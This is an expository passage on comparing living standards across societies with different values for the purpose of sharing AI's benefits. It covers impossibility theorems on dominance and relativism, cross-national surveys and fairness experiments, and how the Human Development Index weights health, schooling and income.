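The problem gets worse when people in different societies weigh the goods differently. Suppose Sana lives in Scola and Femi lives in Ferra, and each receives a package of compute and schooling, written so that (2, 8) means 2 units of compute and 8 of schooling. People in Scola think a unit of schooling is worth two units of compute, so Sana scores a package by adding its compute to twice its schooling. In Ferra the weights are reversed, so Femi adds twice the compute to the schooling.

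There are two reasonable rules for comparing the situations of people in different societies. The first accepts each person's own judgment about which package of goods is better for them. Under the second, called dominance, someone who has more of every good than another person is better off, wherever the two live.

| Judgment | Reason |
|---|---|
| Sana is better off with (2, 8) than with (9, 3) | She scores them 18 and 15 |
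| Sana with (9, 3) is better off than Femi with (8, 2) | She has more of both goods |
| Femi is better off with (8, 2) than with (3, 9) | He scores them 18 and 15 |
| Femi with (3, 9) is better off than Sana with (2, 8) | He has more of both goods |

Each judgment seems fine by itself, but together they rank the packages in a circle. If two people in Scola and two in Ferra held these four packages, a fund could not find the worst-off person, because each would be better off than one of the others.

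The circle also makes it hard to tell whether a gap is closing. Suppose Sana has (2, 8) and Femi has (3, 9), so Femi is ahead on both goods. The fund then changes its programme, leaving Sana with (9, 3) and Femi with (8, 2). Sana, who was behind, thinks she has lost by the change, and Femi, who was ahead, thinks he has gained. Yet Sana is now ahead, because she has more of both goods.

### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

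This result does not depend on a careful choice of numbers. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved a general version for living standards, which they measured by what people manage to do and be, such as being healthy or educated. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found a conflict between dominance and even slight respect for the values of different people or communities. No ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

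- Weak dominance: a person who has more of some goods than someone else, and no less of any, is at least as well off.
- Minimal relativism: there are at least two packages that the ranking puts in one order for one person and in the opposite order for another.
- Transitivity: if one situation is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
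- Continuity: if one package is better for a person than another, it is still better after a small enough change to either of them.

Minimal relativism is very undemanding. Scola and Ferra could agree about almost everything, and the theorem would still apply.

Suppose Sana gives schooling only 1 per cent more weight than compute, and Femi gives compute 1 per cent more weight than schooling. Sana slightly prefers (5, 6) to (6, 5), and Femi slightly prefers (6, 5) to (5, 6). There is no circle yet, because neither package has more of both goods. But by continuity, Femi still prefers the first package after a tiny change to both, so he prefers (5.999, 4.999) to (5.001, 6.001). The circle is now complete, because Sana's (6, 5) has slightly more of both goods than Femi's (5.999, 4.999), and Femi's (5.001, 6.001) has slightly more of both than Sana's (5, 6).

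Giving up continuity would not help much, because the gaps between the four packages in the table are large enough to form a circle without it. Rawls's priority of liberty violates continuity, since no amount of income makes up for even a small loss of basic liberty. But the same circle could still arise among people who have equal liberties and differ in their other goods.

Relaxing transitivity does not help much either. A more general paper, *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008), replaces it with the weaker requirement that the ranking contain no cycles of "better than". The conflict remains if having more of a good makes a person strictly better off. A fund therefore has to limit either dominance or its respect for local values.

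### One set of weights for everyone

The simplest way to avoid circles is to use the same weights everywhere. If the fund gives compute and schooling equal weight, (2, 8) and (8, 2) each score 10, while (9, 3) and (3, 9) each score 12. The ranking is complete and consistent, but it overrules both societies. If the fund moved Sana from (2, 8) to (9, 3) and Femi from (8, 2) to (3, 9), it would report a 20 per cent improvement for each, but both would think they had lost. No single set of weights would satisfy both, because Sana's preference requires compute to have less than five-twelfths of the total weight and Femi's requires more than seven-twelfths.

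Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) proves that whenever two people have different preferences, this principle conflicts with judging a distribution only by the packages in it, and not by who holds them. Two people who each prefer the other's package could swap, but people cannot easily trade schooling or health across borders.

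Fleurbaey and Trannoy find a similar conflict in redistribution. When income is the only good, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one makes the distribution more equal, as long as the giver stays ahead, and this rule is compatible with the Pareto principle. The rule can be extended to transfers of several goods at once from a person who has more of everything to a person who has less. The extended rule is still compatible with the Pareto principle if everyone has the same preferences. If preferences differ, Fleurbaey and Trannoy can construct a loop of five changes among three people who share a fixed stock of goods. Three are transfers of this kind, and the other two give everyone a bundle of goods they prefer to the one they had. Each change counts as an improvement, but the last one restores the original distribution. No such loop is possible when only two people share a fixed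 stock, so the danger is greater for a worldwide fund than for a deal between two parties.

Common weights may still be reasonable sometimes. Fleurbaey and Trannoy accept comparisons that ignore preferences when we have no reliable information about them, or when it would be wrong to act on them. They mention the black market in kidneys, where poor people's willingness to sell is weak evidence of what distribution would be fair. Similarly, if a community gave little weight to schooling for girls, a fund might refuse to provide less of it. Overruling Sana and Femi is harder to defend, because both have respectable preferences.

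### Leaving some pairs unranked

In *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures from 1985, Sen recommends ranking only what we have good grounds to rank. A list of the things that matter is enough to apply dominance, which produces what he calls a "dominance partial ordering". This ordering cannot contain cycles, but it leaves many pairs unranked. It ranks only two of the six pairs among the four packages above. It leaves (2, 8) and (9, 3) unranked for Sana, although she has no doubt about which makes her better off.

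Longer lists of goods leave more pairs of countries unranked. If a country's position on one good were unrelated to its position on the others, one of any two countries would be ahead on both goods in a list of two about half the time. With five goods, as on Rawls's list, one country would be ahead on all of them only one time in 16, and with ten, as on Nussbaum's, one time in 512. Rich countries tend to be ahead on many goods at once, so more pairs can be ranked in practice, but these are mostly pairs of a rich country and a poor one.

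Sen suggests filling some of the gaps by agreeing on a range of weights instead of exact ones. Suppose Ferra and Scola agree that a unit of schooling is worth between half a unit and two units of compute. Then (10, 4) is better than (6, 5), because the order would reverse only if a unit of schooling were worth more than four units of compute. But (2, 8) and (9, 3) remain unranked, because their order changes when a unit of schooling is worth 1.4 units of compute, which is within the agreed range. Sen does not see leaving such pairs unranked as a great failure.

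He also distinguishes a person's own evaluation of living standards from an evaluation by a society's accepted standards. These are different questions, so their answers can differ without paradox. Sana could rank all four situations by Scola's weights, and Femi could rank them by Ferra's, and neither ranking would contain a circle. The circle appears only when a fund takes some judgments from each ranking. But even if both rankings were published, the fund would not know from them where to send its next grant, because each society's weights put someone from the other society at the bottom.

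### Dominance for a core of goods

Pattanaik and Xu prove that the same failure can occur under a compromise in which a fund applies dominance only to a core of goods that everyone values, such as health and basic schooling. Local values would decide the cases in which neither side was ahead on the whole core. One of their examples, taken from the philosopher Caspar Hare, concerns a buyer who judges cars by comfort and style. He always prefers a car with more of both. When the two conflict, he gives comfort more weight when comparing two Mercedes than when comparing two Bentleys. With the right four cars, he could keep exchanging each one for one he prefers until he was back with the first.

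The compromise works if the core contains a single good, or if everyone accepts the same weights within it. Local values can then decide only between people with exactly equal scores on the core. But the smallest gain in health would then outweigh any loss of goods outside the core, which few people would accept.

A guaranteed minimum makes this more reasonable. The fund could rank people by their health until they reach an adequate level, and make no comparisons between people above it. Someone just below that level would still count as worse off than someone just above it, whatever else the two had. But no circle could arise, because once Sana and Femi were both above that level, the fund would leave them to judge their own packages.

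Having more of each core good also has to make people better off. Pattanaik and Xu consider calories, which might be good up to 2,500 a day and bad beyond that. They prove similar theorems for such goods, using a stronger form of continuity. Sen thinks goods with mixed effects are a more serious problem for measures of wealth than for measures of what people can do and be. If so, a core of capabilities would be safer than a core of commodities. More hours with an AI tutor could harm a child who already spends all day at a screen, but being able to read is much less likely to harm them.

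### Giving up dominance between people

The economist Bertil Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne would keep respect for people's own preferences and give up dominance between people. In *Liberal Resourcism*, they consider theories that compare people's resources but not their wellbeing, accept each person's own ranking of packages for that person, and try to be neutral between different ideas of a good life. They define resources broadly enough to include capabilities, so their argument applies to Sen as well as Rawls.

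Formal proofs show that even the very weak rule that people with identical packages have equal shares can lead to a contradiction when people's interests differ. Suppose Sana is better off with (2, 8) than with (9, 3), and Femi is better off with (9, 3) than with (2, 8). Under the rule, they are equally well off if both have (9, 3), so Sana with (2, 8) is better off than Femi with (9, 3), who is better off than Femi with (2, 8). But the rule also makes Sana and Femi equally well off if both have (2, 8), so Sana with (2, 8) would have to be better off than herself with the same package. A fund that sends every society the same package and calls the shares equal therefore contradicts itself if it also accepts each society's view of its own interests.

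Tungodden and Vallentyne also give a more intuitive reason to doubt dominance. Someone with 100 oranges and one apple has more of both than someone with 99 oranges and no apples. But suppose the first person cares almost entirely about apples and the second almost entirely about oranges. It seems odd to say that the first person is better off.

They would instead compare people whose preferences are the same or mirror each other. Sana's and Femi's mirror each other, because schooling plays the same part in her scoring as compute does in his. Sana with (2, 8) would then be equal to Femi with (8, 2), and both would be better off than Sana with (9, 3) or Femi with (3, 9). These rankings don't form a circle, but Femi with (3, 9) now counts as worse off than Sana with (2, 8), even though he has more of both goods. This is defensible, because he has little of what he cares about most. It would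 still be hard for a fund to explain in Scola, and it would give governments a reason to claim that they valued whatever they lacked.

The rule also covers very few real cases, because most people's preferences do not mirror each other so neatly. They cannot if one good has an upper limit and the other does not. Schooling, for example, is limited by the hours in a day, while compute has no comparable limit. Tungodden and Vallentyne call their theory radically incomplete and say it will be of little practical use unless someone can extend it.

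They consider extending it with a reference package. For each person, the fund would work out how many copies of it would be as good as what the person has. If the reference package is one unit of each good, Sana gives it a score of 3. Her own package, (2, 8), scores 18, so it is worth six copies.

| Reference package | Sana with (2, 8) | Sana with (9, 3) | Femi with (8, 2) | Femi with (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
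| 1 compute, 1 schooling | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 compute, 1 schooling | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 1 compute, 2 schooling | 3.6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

Every row respects Sana's and Femi's own preferences and gives a complete ranking without cycles. But who is ahead depends on the reference package. If it contains mostly compute, Sana is better off than Femi whichever of these packages they hold, because she cares less about compute and would need more copies of the reference package to match what she has. If it contains mostly schooling, Femi is always ahead. Tungodden and Vallentyne see no neutral way to choose the reference package, so the dispute about weights becomes a dispute about what goes into it.

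### Large gaps

These proofs are all compatible with having a list of goods and reporting each one separately. Sen notes that if people's food has improved and their housing has got worse, it is useful to know both facts even if we cannot say whether their lives have improved overall. A fund could use such a report to decide that a country needs houses.

The proofs also allow comparisons like Miller's between France and Niger. The circle depended on small leads, such as Sana's (9, 3) over Femi's (8, 2). If the fund judges one person better off than another only when they have more than twice as much of both goods, circles are impossible with the weights in this example. A person with more than twice as much of both always has the higher score, even when the fund scores Sana by Scola's weights and Femi by Ferra's. All the fund's judgments, including those it takes from Sana and Femi about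 their own packages, then agree with a single set of scores.

This test suits income better than life expectancy, since people in the healthiest country do not live twice as long as people in the least healthy one. The gap the fund needs, and therefore how many comparisons it can make, also depends on how much the societies actually disagree about what goods are worth. If one society gave 80 per cent of the weight to industry and the other gave it 20 per cent, the fund could safely compare people only when one had more than four times as much of everything. If their weights differed by 1 per cent, a lead of just over 1 per cent would be enough.

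## What surveys and experiments show about agreement on goods

Surveys can help show how closely societies agree about what goods are worth, but people can agree in different ways. Femi and Sana might both name compute and schooling as important. They might also rank the two the same way, or agree on a rate of exchange, meaning how much more of one makes up for less of the other. An index needs agreement on rates of exchange, but very few surveys measure them. Most show only whether people name the same goods, and some reveal a little about how people rank them.

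### Six choices from sixteen

While governments were drafting development goals for the years after 2015, the United Nations (UN) ran a survey called My World. It listed 16 issues and asked people to choose the six that mattered most to them and their families. More than 7 million people had voted by December 2014, according to UN News' *‘7 million voices’ weigh in on future development agenda in UN survey* (2014). The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2014) reported that their top choices were a good education, better healthcare and better job opportunities.

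People in different regions chose similar issues. In results that IISD covered in 2013, six of the 16 issues made the top ten in all five regions: education, health, water, food, honest and responsive government, and protection against crime and violence. If each region had picked its ten at random, we would expect only one or two issues to appear on all five lists, so the overlap is unlikely to be an accident. Men and women had the same top seven.

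The order of priorities varied more. Business Insider's *Here Are The Top Priorities For Different Types Of People* describes the first 1.5 million votes. People in more developed countries were more likely to choose honest government, and those in the most developed countries cared less about healthcare and much more about forests, rivers and oceans. The worldwide order depended on who had voted. IISD (2013) reported that honest government came second in February 2013, when people in the most developed countries dominated the responses. By the end of 2014, most voters lived in less developed countries, and jobs had replaced honest government in the top three.

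Even if the ranking of goods were stable, a fund could not derive the weights for an index from it. A vote for education doesn't show how much healthcare the voter would give up for it, and a vote for jobs counts the same whether the voter is desperate for one or chose jobs to fill a sixth space.

The UN's choice of options also created some of the agreement. Devex's *The United Nations wants to hear from you!* lists many of them, including clean water, roads, and phone and Internet access. The 16 options did not include leisure, time with relatives or a place to worship. When a survey offers mostly things that governments and aid agencies provide, people have little chance to disagree about anything else. In *Education Wins*, Oye also criticises the idea that people should have to choose between food and protection from violence.

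Oye also calls the selection of voters haphazard. According to the Nelson Mandela Foundation's *UN's My World survey reveals what the world wants*, more than five million people voted on paper, so the survey wasn't limited to people with Internet access. But 70 per cent of voters were under 30, and young people have reasons to favour schools and jobs. Collecting more votes in the same way would not correct this age imbalance.

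### Open discussions with poor people

The World Bank's Voices of the Poor project used a more open, participatory method, in which poor people describe and analyse their own situation. In 1999, researchers worked with more than 20,000 poor women and men in 23 countries. Narayan, Chambers and colleagues report in *Voices of the Poor* that people's experiences had "striking similarities" despite very different political, social and economic conditions, and that the common theme was powerlessness. The World Bank's *Global synthesis* calls the project the first large comparative study to use participatory methods.

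Participants described a good life as one with material wellbeing, physical wellbeing, security, freedom of choice and action, and good social relations, according to project text in RRojas Databank's *What the Poor Say*. This list overlaps with the philosophers' lists but matches none of them exactly. Rawls's primary goods include income and free choice of occupation, but not health or social relations, which are both on Nussbaum's list. Participants' complaints about powerlessness resemble what Hoitink calls domination.

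The researchers grouped people's answers under these five headings, which are broad enough that they can hide disagreement. "Good social relations" might mean obedient children to one villager and freedom from interfering relatives to another. Miller could object that the heading is no more useful than "access to enlightenment" was for comparing a church with a school. But many answers were specific. People everywhere mentioned lack of food, shelter and clothing, and many wanted enough to eat all year. They also valued assets, which in rural areas meant land that nobody could take from them. People may share an aim but need different goods to achieve it, as with Smith's linen shirt.

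Chambers and colleagues observe that, in material terms, "enough" for a good life is not a lot. This may be wisdom about what makes a life go well, or the participants may have adapted to deprivation. We can't tell which from interviews alone. All the participants were poor, so the similarities between them do not show that rich and poor societies agree. The project supports a guaranteed minimum better than it supports a complete ranking, because hunger and insecurity troubled people in so many places.

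### Whether the same questions measure the same thing

A fund could ask people how their lives are going instead of which goods they want. The Global Flourishing Study does this in 22 countries and territories. According to *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, the polling company Gallup surveyed the study's national samples mostly in 2023, and they ranged from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States.

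One of the study's main measures is the Secure Flourish Index, which has 12 questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial stability. *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany* explains that researchers can leave out the two financial questions when they are interested in "ends" rather than "means". A follower of Rawls would instead keep the financial questions and drop those about happiness.

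An average score of 7 in Ferra and 6 in Scola tells us little if people in the two societies use the scale differently. Statisticians check for this by testing for measurement invariance, which has three increasingly strict levels:

- Configural: the questions fall into the same groups in each country.
- Metric: the same difference in how well people are doing produces the same difference in their answers.
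- Scalar: people who are doing equally well give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

Suppose people in Scola find it boastful to call their lives excellent, and score themselves one point lower than equally happy people in Ferra. The index would fail the scalar test and make Scola look worse off than it is. The index could still pass the metric test, because a one-point gain would mean the same in both places. A fund could then compare how much the two societies had gained from AI, but not tell which was worse off. That would be a serious problem for a fund that gave priority to the worst off.

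Before the Global Flourishing Study began, *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* tested the index in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico. The index passed the configural and metric tests but only partly passed the scalar test, which means some questions worked differently from country to country. The researchers concluded that the index is "culturally universal". This seems too strong, because the global study covers about 20 places beyond these five.

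Adding up the answers may also be misleading. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, based on a survey of 1,217 adults, found that the questions were valid but measured more than one thing. Happiness, mental health and meaning were closely correlated, while the other areas were less so. A country's total could therefore stay the same while its people became happier but lonelier.

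Narrower questions seem to work better across cultures. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales* examined answers from 4,928 people in the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda about problems such as having too little water to drink or wash their hands. The scale met or came close to the usual standards for the scalar test, so researchers can compare average scores across these countries. People probably understand thirst in much the same way everywhere, but this is harder to say of a meaningful life. An AI fund might do better to ask whether people can get medical advice when ill than how satisfied they are with their health.

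These tests show only whether people understand questions in the same way. People in Ferra and Scola could use every scale identically and still disagree about whether relationships matter more than money.

### Dividing money won by luck or by merit

People who agree on a metric could still disagree about how to divide what it measures. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fairness Across the World* by having more than 65,000 people in 60 countries divide real money. These countries contain 80 per cent of the world's population, according to a 2020 presentation by Almås and colleagues. Gallup ran the experiment in 2018 with at least 1,000 people in each country and more than 3,600 in China.

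Each participant decided how to divide the earnings of two workers who had done a job online. One worker had received $6, adjusted for local prices, and the other nothing. In the American version, participants could leave this as it was, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Some participants were told that a lottery had decided who got the money, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group was told that a lottery had decided, but that half of any money they took from the winner would be lost before it reached the other worker.

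The researchers scored each decision with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if both workers have the same and 1 if one has everything. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports an average of 0.366 when luck had decided and 0.678 when performance had. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) explains that this is an 85 per cent increase in the inequality people left in place, and doesn't mean that 85 per cent of them supported unequal pay. Making redistribution costly increased inequality by only 14 per cent.

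Almås and colleagues distinguish between libertarians, who accept both kinds of inequality, egalitarians, who accept neither, and meritocrats, who accept inequality due to performance but not to luck. Each participant saw only one situation, so nobody could tell which view a particular person held. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, explain how to estimate each view's share of a population instead. The share who accept inequality due to luck are the libertarians, and the share who divide the money equally even when one worker performed better are the egalitarians. The rest are meritocrats. Worldwide, 37 per cent of people are meritocrats, 37 per cent are libertarians and 27 per cent are egalitarians (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Rutar also gives the countries with the largest shares of meritocrats and libertarians:

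| Most meritocrats | Share | Most libertarians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 70% | China | 71% |
| Australia | 68% | Vietnam | 64% |
| Italy | 65% | Uganda | 63% |

Countries differ mostly in their views on luck. Richer countries tend to have more meritocrats, with a correlation of 0.62 between the share of meritocrats and the logarithm of income per head in the 2022 analysis. Almås and colleagues do not know whether meritocratic views help countries build institutions that make them rich, or whether living under those institutions changes people's views.

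These results matter for AI because people can credit its gains to luck or merit. They may be more willing to accept a wide gap between countries if they credit the gains to talented engineers than if they think birthplace decides who benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from circumstances of birth depends on the premise that we should correct for luck, so it might persuade more people in Canada than in Vietnam. It could still appeal widely, because Almås and colleagues find that people worldwide believe luck plays a greater role than merit in creating inequality.

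The experiment does not address Miller's metric problem, because participants had only dollars to divide. They also judged two workers from the same online marketplace, and someone who would share money equally between those workers might not share a country's wealth with foreigners. *Public International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) provides some evidence on this. In a survey of 12,000 people in 11 rich countries, majorities accepted almost all the global redistribution policies it tested. This is encouraging for benefit sharing, although people can approve of a policy in a survey and object when they have to pay taxes for it.

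### Whether people in China really accept luck

The results for China are surprising because the country has selected officials by examination for many centuries. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-meritocrats or choice-reluctant meritocrats?*, suspected that many Chinese participants were reluctant to interfere at all. If one worker starts with all the money, a participant who leaves it alone appears to approve of extreme inequality.

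They ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, but varied the starting split. Half the students saw one worker with 12 units of money and the other with none, while the other half saw a split of 7 and 5. Chinese students left the split unchanged more often than French students in both cases. The Chinese students who changed it distinguished clearly between luck and merit. When the starting split was 12 and 0, they gave the worker with none about as much as the French students did.

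A convinced libertarian would also leave both splits alone, so Belguise and colleagues added cases in which it was unclear how much the winner deserved the money, for example because the workers had had unequal opportunities. Chinese students responded to these differences as much as French students did, though a libertarian would have no reason to respond to them. Students from working-class and farming families were especially reluctant to change the split. Belguise and colleagues think such people may feel they have little power to decide how others share money.

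Their explanation is plausible, but elite students are not typical of China, and comparing only those who made a change excludes any real libertarians. Answers to direct questions give the explanation some further support. *Inequality acceptance in China*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes a large survey in which people in China considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. They supported government redistribution more than Americans did and about as much as Germans did.

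Ferreira, Gisselquist and Tarp (2025), in *Is inequality always unfair?*, find that people in Mozambique and Vietnam also accept inequality more readily when it reflects merit, even though Vietnam is near the top of the libertarian table. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, find that most respondents held intermediate positions and few were strict egalitarians or libertarians. So sorting people into three types probably exaggerates how sharply they disagree.

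The researchers controlled the facts that participants received, but participants may have interpreted those facts differently. In an interview for Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden says that some cultures have no concept of luck because they see meaning in everything that happens. Someone who thinks this way might believe that the lottery winner was meant to win.

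### What people want from AI

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge et al., 2024) compared the preferences of European Americans, African Americans and people in China. The Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups. If a fund measured AI's benefits by how much control users had, it would miss part of what many of the Chinese participants wanted. A fund that assumed everyone in a country wanted the same thing would also be wrong.

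Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran a much larger study in December 2025. Over one week, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages (Anthropic, *What 81,000 people*). It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude sorted the answers into categories (The Next Web, *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*). The most common wish was professional excellence, at 19 per cent, followed by personal transformation and help with managing life, at 14 per cent each (daily.dev, *What 81,000 people want from AI*).

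An open question lets people answer in their own words, but sorting the answers into categories afterwards can group different goals together, much as a preset menu would. A teacher in Peru who wants to teach better and a trader in London who wants to earn more might both count under professional excellence. Even so, the three leading categories cover less than half of the answers, so users don't seem to agree on one main benefit.

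Everyone in the study already used Claude, so it left out people without Internet access and would be unlikely to include someone like the nearly blind farmer. This could make societies look more alike than they are, since people who use the same AI product may also have similar jobs and education. Interviewing people without access would help, but those who have never used a model may ask little of it because they have less experience than Anthropic's users and don't know what it can do.

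The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public participation in decisions about AI, tries to recruit a sample that represents the world. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. An AI-assisted tool collects participants' opinions and their reasons. An eighth round, with Windfall Trust, dealt directly with sharing AI's wealth. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes this round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries considered what economic future they wanted from AI.

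A sample like this can give a rough picture of world opinion, but it averages only about 16 people per country. If eight of 16 randomly chosen people favoured cash payments, the true share in their country could easily be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. Researchers could therefore estimate from the survey that half the world wanted cash and still not know whether Ferra and Scola disagreed about it.

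Other polls cover countries in more depth but tend to ask different questions. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) asked people in 21 countries how they saw AI's effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes polls from 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. Similar levels of optimism don't show that people want the same benefits, since people in one country could hope for better hospitals and those in another for cheaper films.

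Gallup is asking people in more than 140 countries about AI in 2026. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho warn that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, because knowledge and use of AI vary so widely between countries.

### From opinions to reasons

If better surveys found that almost everyone wanted the same goods from AI, a common list would be easier to adopt but not necessarily fair. People might agree because they had never heard of the alternatives or had given up hope of anything better. Some may also go along with a distribution because they don't feel entitled to change it, as Belguise and colleagues' study of students suggests. Rawls's overlapping consensus requires more than such agreement, since people have to accept the principles for reasons of their own.

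Other researchers have asked people to choose principles without knowing how they would benefit. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 participants. In an online game, each participant gathered wood in a group with three computer players. Some players had fields full of trees, while others had very few trees. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help most where it would produce the most wood or give priority to the worst-off players.

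Participants who did not know which field they had when they chose were more likely to give priority to the worst off than those who knew, and they more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. They were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. This makes it harder to dismiss the choice as self-interest, although people who fear ending up with the worst field also have a selfish reason to protect whoever gets it.

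Everyone in the game wanted wood, so the metric was already settled and participants had to choose only a distributive principle. A test closer to global benefit sharing would have two goods, such as wood and free time, and would hide from participants which one they would come to value more. They would then have to decide how to compare a player with plenty of wood to one with plenty of free time.

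## How countries are compared, from development indexes to measures of AI use

Governments already compare countries that have different values, without first agreeing on what each good is worth. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries by health, schooling and income since 1990, and politicians worldwide quote its results. The rankings depend on the weight given to each measure, which is easy to overlook in a published table. Measures of countries' shares of AI are much newer and often rank the same countries differently.

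### How the Human Development Index works

The economist Mahbub ul Haq created the Human Development Index (HDI) as an alternative to national income. Sen helped him, despite first thinking a single number would be too crude. The index measures health by life expectancy. It measures schooling by the number of years a child starting school can expect to complete and the average number completed by adults aged 25 and over.

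UNDP turns each figure into a score between 0 and 1 by measuring how far a country has got between two fixed "goalposts".

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 |
| Gross national income per head | $100 | $75,000 |

Each score is the distance from the minimum divided by the distance between the minimum and the maximum. The education score is the average of two such scores. For income, UNDP uses the logarithm, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000. As Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026) explains, UNDP then takes the geometric mean of the three scores by multiplying them together and taking the cube root. A country with one very low score does worse by this method than by an ordinary average.

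UNDP's newest figures are for 2025. Bhagatkar (2026), in *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700*, reports that India had a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected years of schooling, 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332 per head, adjusted for local prices.

- Health: (72.5 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) = 0.808
- Education: (13 ÷ 18 + 7.3 ÷ 15) ÷ 2 = 0.604
- Income: ln(10,332 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(75,000 ÷ 100) = 0.701
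- HDI: the cube root of 0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701 = 0.699

UNDP's published figure is 0.700, and rounding in the published components explains the difference. The "high human development" group starts at 0.700, so India has just entered it for the first time, but its rank was 127th of 193 in both 2024 and 2025 (Makhana Mornings, *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged*, 2026). Bangladesh's score rose from 0.678 to 0.681 over the same year, while its rank slipped from 133rd to 134th (Dhaka Courier, *Bangladesh’s HDI Ranking Slipped. Where Did We Lose Momentum?*). Ranks alone are not much use to someone who cares about a guaranteed minimum, who would look at the scores, or to someone who cares about equality between countries, who would look at the gaps between scores.

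The goalposts also involve value judgments. UNDP justifies the $75,000 ceiling with a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once household income reached about that level. Later research has disputed the finding, which concerned households in a single country. The ceiling still affects Brunei, whose income per head was $75,827 in 2023. More income cannot raise Brunei's score, so it can climb the ranking only through health and schooling.

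### What happens when the weights change

Kazakhstan and Costa Rica are a good test because their Human Development Index (HDI) scores are close but their strengths differ. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) puts Kazakhstan at 0.837 for 2023, two places above Costa Rica at 0.833.

| | Kazakhstan | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 74.4 years | 80.8 years |
| Expected schooling | 14.0 years | 16.3 years |
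| Mean schooling | 12.5 years | 8.8 years |
| Income per head | $30,989 | $23,417 |
| Health score | 0.837 | 0.935 |
| Education score | 0.806 | 0.746 |
| Income score | 0.866 | 0.824 |

Neither country dominates the other. Costa Ricans live longer and their children can expect more schooling, while Kazakhstan has more income and better-schooled adults. The equal weights decide the order, and other weights give other results. (The first row is 0.001 below the published scores, again because of rounding.)

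| Weights | Kazakhstan | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| A third each, as in the HDI | 0.836 | 0.832 |
| Half on health, a quarter each on education and income | 0.836 | 0.856 |
| Half on education, a quarter each on health and income | 0.828 | 0.809 |
| Half on income, a quarter each on health and education | 0.843 | 0.830 |

Costa Rica moves ahead if the weight on health rises from the current 33 per cent to a little over 36 per cent, with the rest split evenly. Few people could confidently defend a weight of 33 per cent over one of 37.

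The order also depends on how education and life expectancy are scored, although these choices don't look like weights. If the education score counted only the years of schooling that children can expect, Costa Rica would lead by 0.887 to 0.826. If UNDP raised the minimum life expectancy in its formula from 20 years to 30, Costa Rica would lead by 0.828 to 0.826, because a higher minimum makes the same difference in life expectancy count for more.

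Every index of this kind also sets an exchange rate between its goods, and the HDI's rate varies from country to country. An extra year of life expectancy raises India's score by as much as about $950 of extra annual income per head. In Kazakhstan, the equivalent is about $3,450. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the HDI for implying that longer lives are worth so much less in poor countries. The two sums are similar as shares of income, however, at 9 and 11 per cent. Still, the people of India and Kazakhstan didn't choose these rates, and most people who quote the index have probably never heard of them.

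These problems affect comparisons between countries that are close together in the HDI table, not those that are far apart. For example, Kazakhstan's 2023 figures are better than India's 2025 figures on all four indicators, so no choice of weights could put India ahead.

### What national averages hide

A country's HDI does not show how its people share health, schooling and income. UNDP publishes a second index that lowers the score for inequality in each dimension. Bhagatkar reports that India's score falls by 30 per cent to 0.490, and India would rank ten places lower on this index. UNDP estimates income per head at $15,069 for Indian men and $5,290 for Indian women. The HDI would rise if AI doubled the incomes of a small group of engineers and nobody else gained.

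The index also does not measure what people learn in school, as Makhana Mornings notes. If AI tutors in Scola taught children twice as much in the same number of years, Scola's education score would not change. It would rise if Ferra-style schools kept bored teenagers in class for another year.

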